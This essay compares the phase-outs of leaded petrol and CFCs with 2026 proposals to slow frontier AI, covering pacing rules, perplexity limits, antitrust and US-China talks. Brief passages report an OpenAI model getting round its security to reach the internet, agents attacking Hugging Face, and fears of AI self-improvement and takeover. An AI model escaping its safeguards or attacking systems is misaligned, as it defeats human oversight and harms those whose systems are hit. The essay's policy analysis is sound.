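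Leaded petrol was already being phased out when Needleman published, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers wanted to fit from 1975. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel for its cars. EPA required large petrol stations to sell unleaded from July 1974 and, on health grounds, ordered refineries to reduce the lead in their other petrol. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority held that EPA could act on a significant risk without proving that exhaust fumes had already injured anyone.

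From 1982, refineries could trade their lead allowances. Suppose two refineries each make 10 million gallons of gasoline under a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. If one can get down to 0.9 grams cheaply, it can sell its unused 2 million grams to the other, which may then use 1.3 grams per gallon. The total remains 22 million grams, but the refinery with the lower costs makes more of the reduction. EPA estimated that trading saved about a fifth of the cost. The agency then cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986, and the law ended sales of leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996.

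The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990. Blood levels closely followed sales of leaded petrol, although petrol does not explain the whole decline because food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead in this period.

Poorer countries took much longer to phase out leaded petrol. The last large producer of the lead additive, the British company Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale in Dayton.

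### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced refrigerants that could poison a household. CFCs don't burn and hardly react with anything, so companies also used them in spray cans and insulating foam.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases went. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. There the radiation splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

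Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions that destroy ozone leave the chlorine from CFCs free again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also allowed them to reach the ozone layer. In this respect they resemble AI more closely than leaded petrol does, because drivers gained nothing from the property that made lead poisonous. But chemists could still separate the benefit from the danger, since a similar molecule with some hydrogen in it works in a refrigerator and breaks down mostly in the lower atmosphere.

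The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which was easy because cheaper propellants existed. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in the 1970s to stop making them if there was credible evidence of harm, but largely gave up its search for substitutes around 1980. The substitutes would have cost several times as much, so nobody would have bought them while CFCs were legal.

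In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent in roughly a decade. The following year DuPont supported international limits on CFCs and said it could supply substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In March 1988, after a panel of scientists had also found ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The company could afford to stop because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue and it was well placed to sell their replacements.

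Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion.

The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by 1998. Scientific and technical panels had to report at least every four years, and the parties could tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty for each country to ratify. In 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

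The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about ten more years to phase out CFCs, and a fund set up in 1990 has since paid them more than $4 billion for the extra cost of converting factories. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could lose its supply by refusing to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

According to the UN's 2022 assessment, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. But one group of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

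Some manufacturers also violated the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China, where investigators found foam manufacturers still using the gas because it was cheap. Global emissions fell back by 2019 after China cracked down. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase.

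### What a phase-out needs

Both products had characteristics that made a phase-out possible.

| Condition | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Other additives, better refining | Similar but less stable gases | None for the dangerous abilities; the current model can stand in for the next one |
| Few producers | A handful made the additive | About 20 companies | Few at the frontier, but others follow within months |
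| Detectable breaches | A simple test of the fuel | Air samples, even from another country | Outsiders can see large data centres but not what runs in them |
| Benefits above costs for the main states | Yes, by EPA's estimate | Yes, even for the United States alone | No agreed estimate |

A company that wants software to find security holes can't switch to a model without that ability. A law that only delayed the next model would burden the company much less, because it could keep using the current one. The lack of a substitute is therefore a strong objection to banning frontier models but a weak one to releasing them more slowly.

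Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI, so two governments could restrict most of the training. They also note that models one generation behind are often free to download. Unlike CFCs, which DuPont's competitors had to manufacture, these models can be copied as files. A limit set at today's frontier may apply to only a few producers now, but it would apply to many more companies in a year.

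Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 because it has no natural source and spreads through the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Training a forbidden AI model emits nothing comparable. Even with this evidence, it took six years for anyone to report the CFC-11 problem. Such a delay matters more for AI models, which change quickly, than for a gas whose damage grows slowly.

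A government that expects its country to gain from phasing out a hazardous substance, whatever other countries do, has little reason to cheat on an agreement to phase it out. No comparable estimate exists of what a country would gain by slowing AI, and it would gain less from slowing alone if a rival built the same model a few months later.

Leaded petrol shows that meeting the conditions isn't enough. In the 1920s one company sold the additive, and anyone could test for it. Changing Lanes adds that Midgley had already shown that ethanol also stopped engine knock, and that General Motors preferred lead because the company could patent it. Lead was also much easier to supply, since ethanol had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel. But governments lacked an independent estimate of the harm, and Kehoe's rule kept them from getting one for half a century.

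The tradable permits used for lead in gasoline would be a poor model for AI. The harm from lead depended on the total amount, and it mattered little which refinery used it, but most of the danger from frontier models may come from the most capable one. If five developers had tradable allowances of training compute, one could buy the others' allowances and train the model that the limit was supposed to prevent.

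### Attempts to slow down in 2026

AI companies themselves began proposing limits in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might eventually improve themselves without people. Scientific American reports that the company suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements covering intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The best known of these agreements, signed in 1987, eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and let each side station inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country. Those inspectors could recognise a missile leaving the factory, but it would be harder for inspectors to recognise a trained model.

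In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet. He wanted evaluators embedded in every frontier company, limits agreed among democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

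Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the size or speed of training, so it is more like a chemical plant's safety plan than a phase-out.

Companies have also held back their own work. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after one got round its security and reached the internet. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying this came at a "real competitive cost". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said no incident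 had prompted this. The company is using the time to better protect its model weights and to move staff from improving abilities to safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continue, which will make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. How much this slows a company depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets the company back by w × (1 − 1/s) days.

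| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | about 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | about 11 days | 72 days |

The wait therefore has little effect while models improve research only slightly, and a larger effect if self-improvement becomes rapid. This design is sensible, but an inspector would need to be inside the company to see whether it was waiting.

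Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block models above certain levels of ability unless the developer has matching safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a similar proposal on the same day, saying there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company suggests measuring progress towards such a limit with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. If a model gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words.

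CFC-11 is the same substance in every laboratory, but developers calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist concedes in UA.News. The companies would first have to agree on which text to use and how to do the calculation. Even then, perplexity would measure how well a model predicts words in general, and two models with the same perplexity could differ in how well they hack or how easily people can monitor them.

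OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would punish a company that ignored the limits. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the proposal's argument that shared standards are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. DuPont had the same problem with its expensive substitutes, and its solution was a law that applied to everyone. Amodei asks for such a law. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports it but doubts that required tests and risk reports would stop a company determined to evade them. He adds that the evaluators now inside the companies have less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

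### The case against slowing

If AI brings the benefits its developers expect, delaying it harms people who would have been helped sooner. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable soon afterwards. If AI will eventually prevent 100,000 deaths a year, getting there six weeks sooner would save about 11,500 lives. But reducing the chance of human extinction by two in a million would save 16,000 lives in expectation, out of 8 billion. So even a reduction that small could justify a six-week delay, provided the delay actually achieves it. A company can better justify the delay if it spends the six weeks improving security than if it simply waits.

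Pausing training might also lead to a bigger jump later, because factories would keep making chips. This is a fair objection to a pause of several years but a weak one to a six-week pause, since at recent growth rates a developer could use only about a fifth more training compute when it resumed.

Others suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would hurt its competitors. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues in UA.News that slower development benefits the leading companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence. On the other side, Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown when he was chief executive of Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if companies trained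 fewer models.

DuPont stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol, and some Europeans suspected that the Americans were keen on the treaty because they wanted to sell substitutes. They may have been partly right, but the treaty still helped the ozone layer. Examining who would have to comply is a better protection against self-interested proposals than questioning motives. Amodei says the rules he proposes should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the exact boundary to a regulator, so small developers cannot yet tell whether they would have to follow them.

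The companies may also break antitrust law if they agree to slow down, because they would be competitors jointly restricting output. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wants governments to allow limited exceptions for safety. Officials would have to watch such an exception closely, since a secret agreement to delay products looks the same whether its purpose is safety or higher prices.

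### Washington and Beijing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Zvi replies that this is an objection to the United States pausing alone, and asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that included everyone.

The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could delay by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, which seems acceptable. The extra year or two that he hoped for in September would use up all of it unless China slowed down as well.

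Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow down. Their first step, in September, was a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

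The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety, but Trump told the assembled leaders that he opposed global regulation. In 1987, by contrast, the American government was among those pressing hardest for limits on CFCs.

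The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, a measure similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened the rules on using such chips remotely, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China objected. A country could escape the Montreal restrictions by joining the treaty and cutting its use of CFCs, but China cannot get the chips by accepting limits on AI. The chip restrictions may therefore slow China down, but they give it no reason to agree to anything. If Washington offered to relax them in return for inspections, China would have more reason to accept limits, though the United States would risk losing its lead if the inspectors missed something. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*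 reports that the presidents are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
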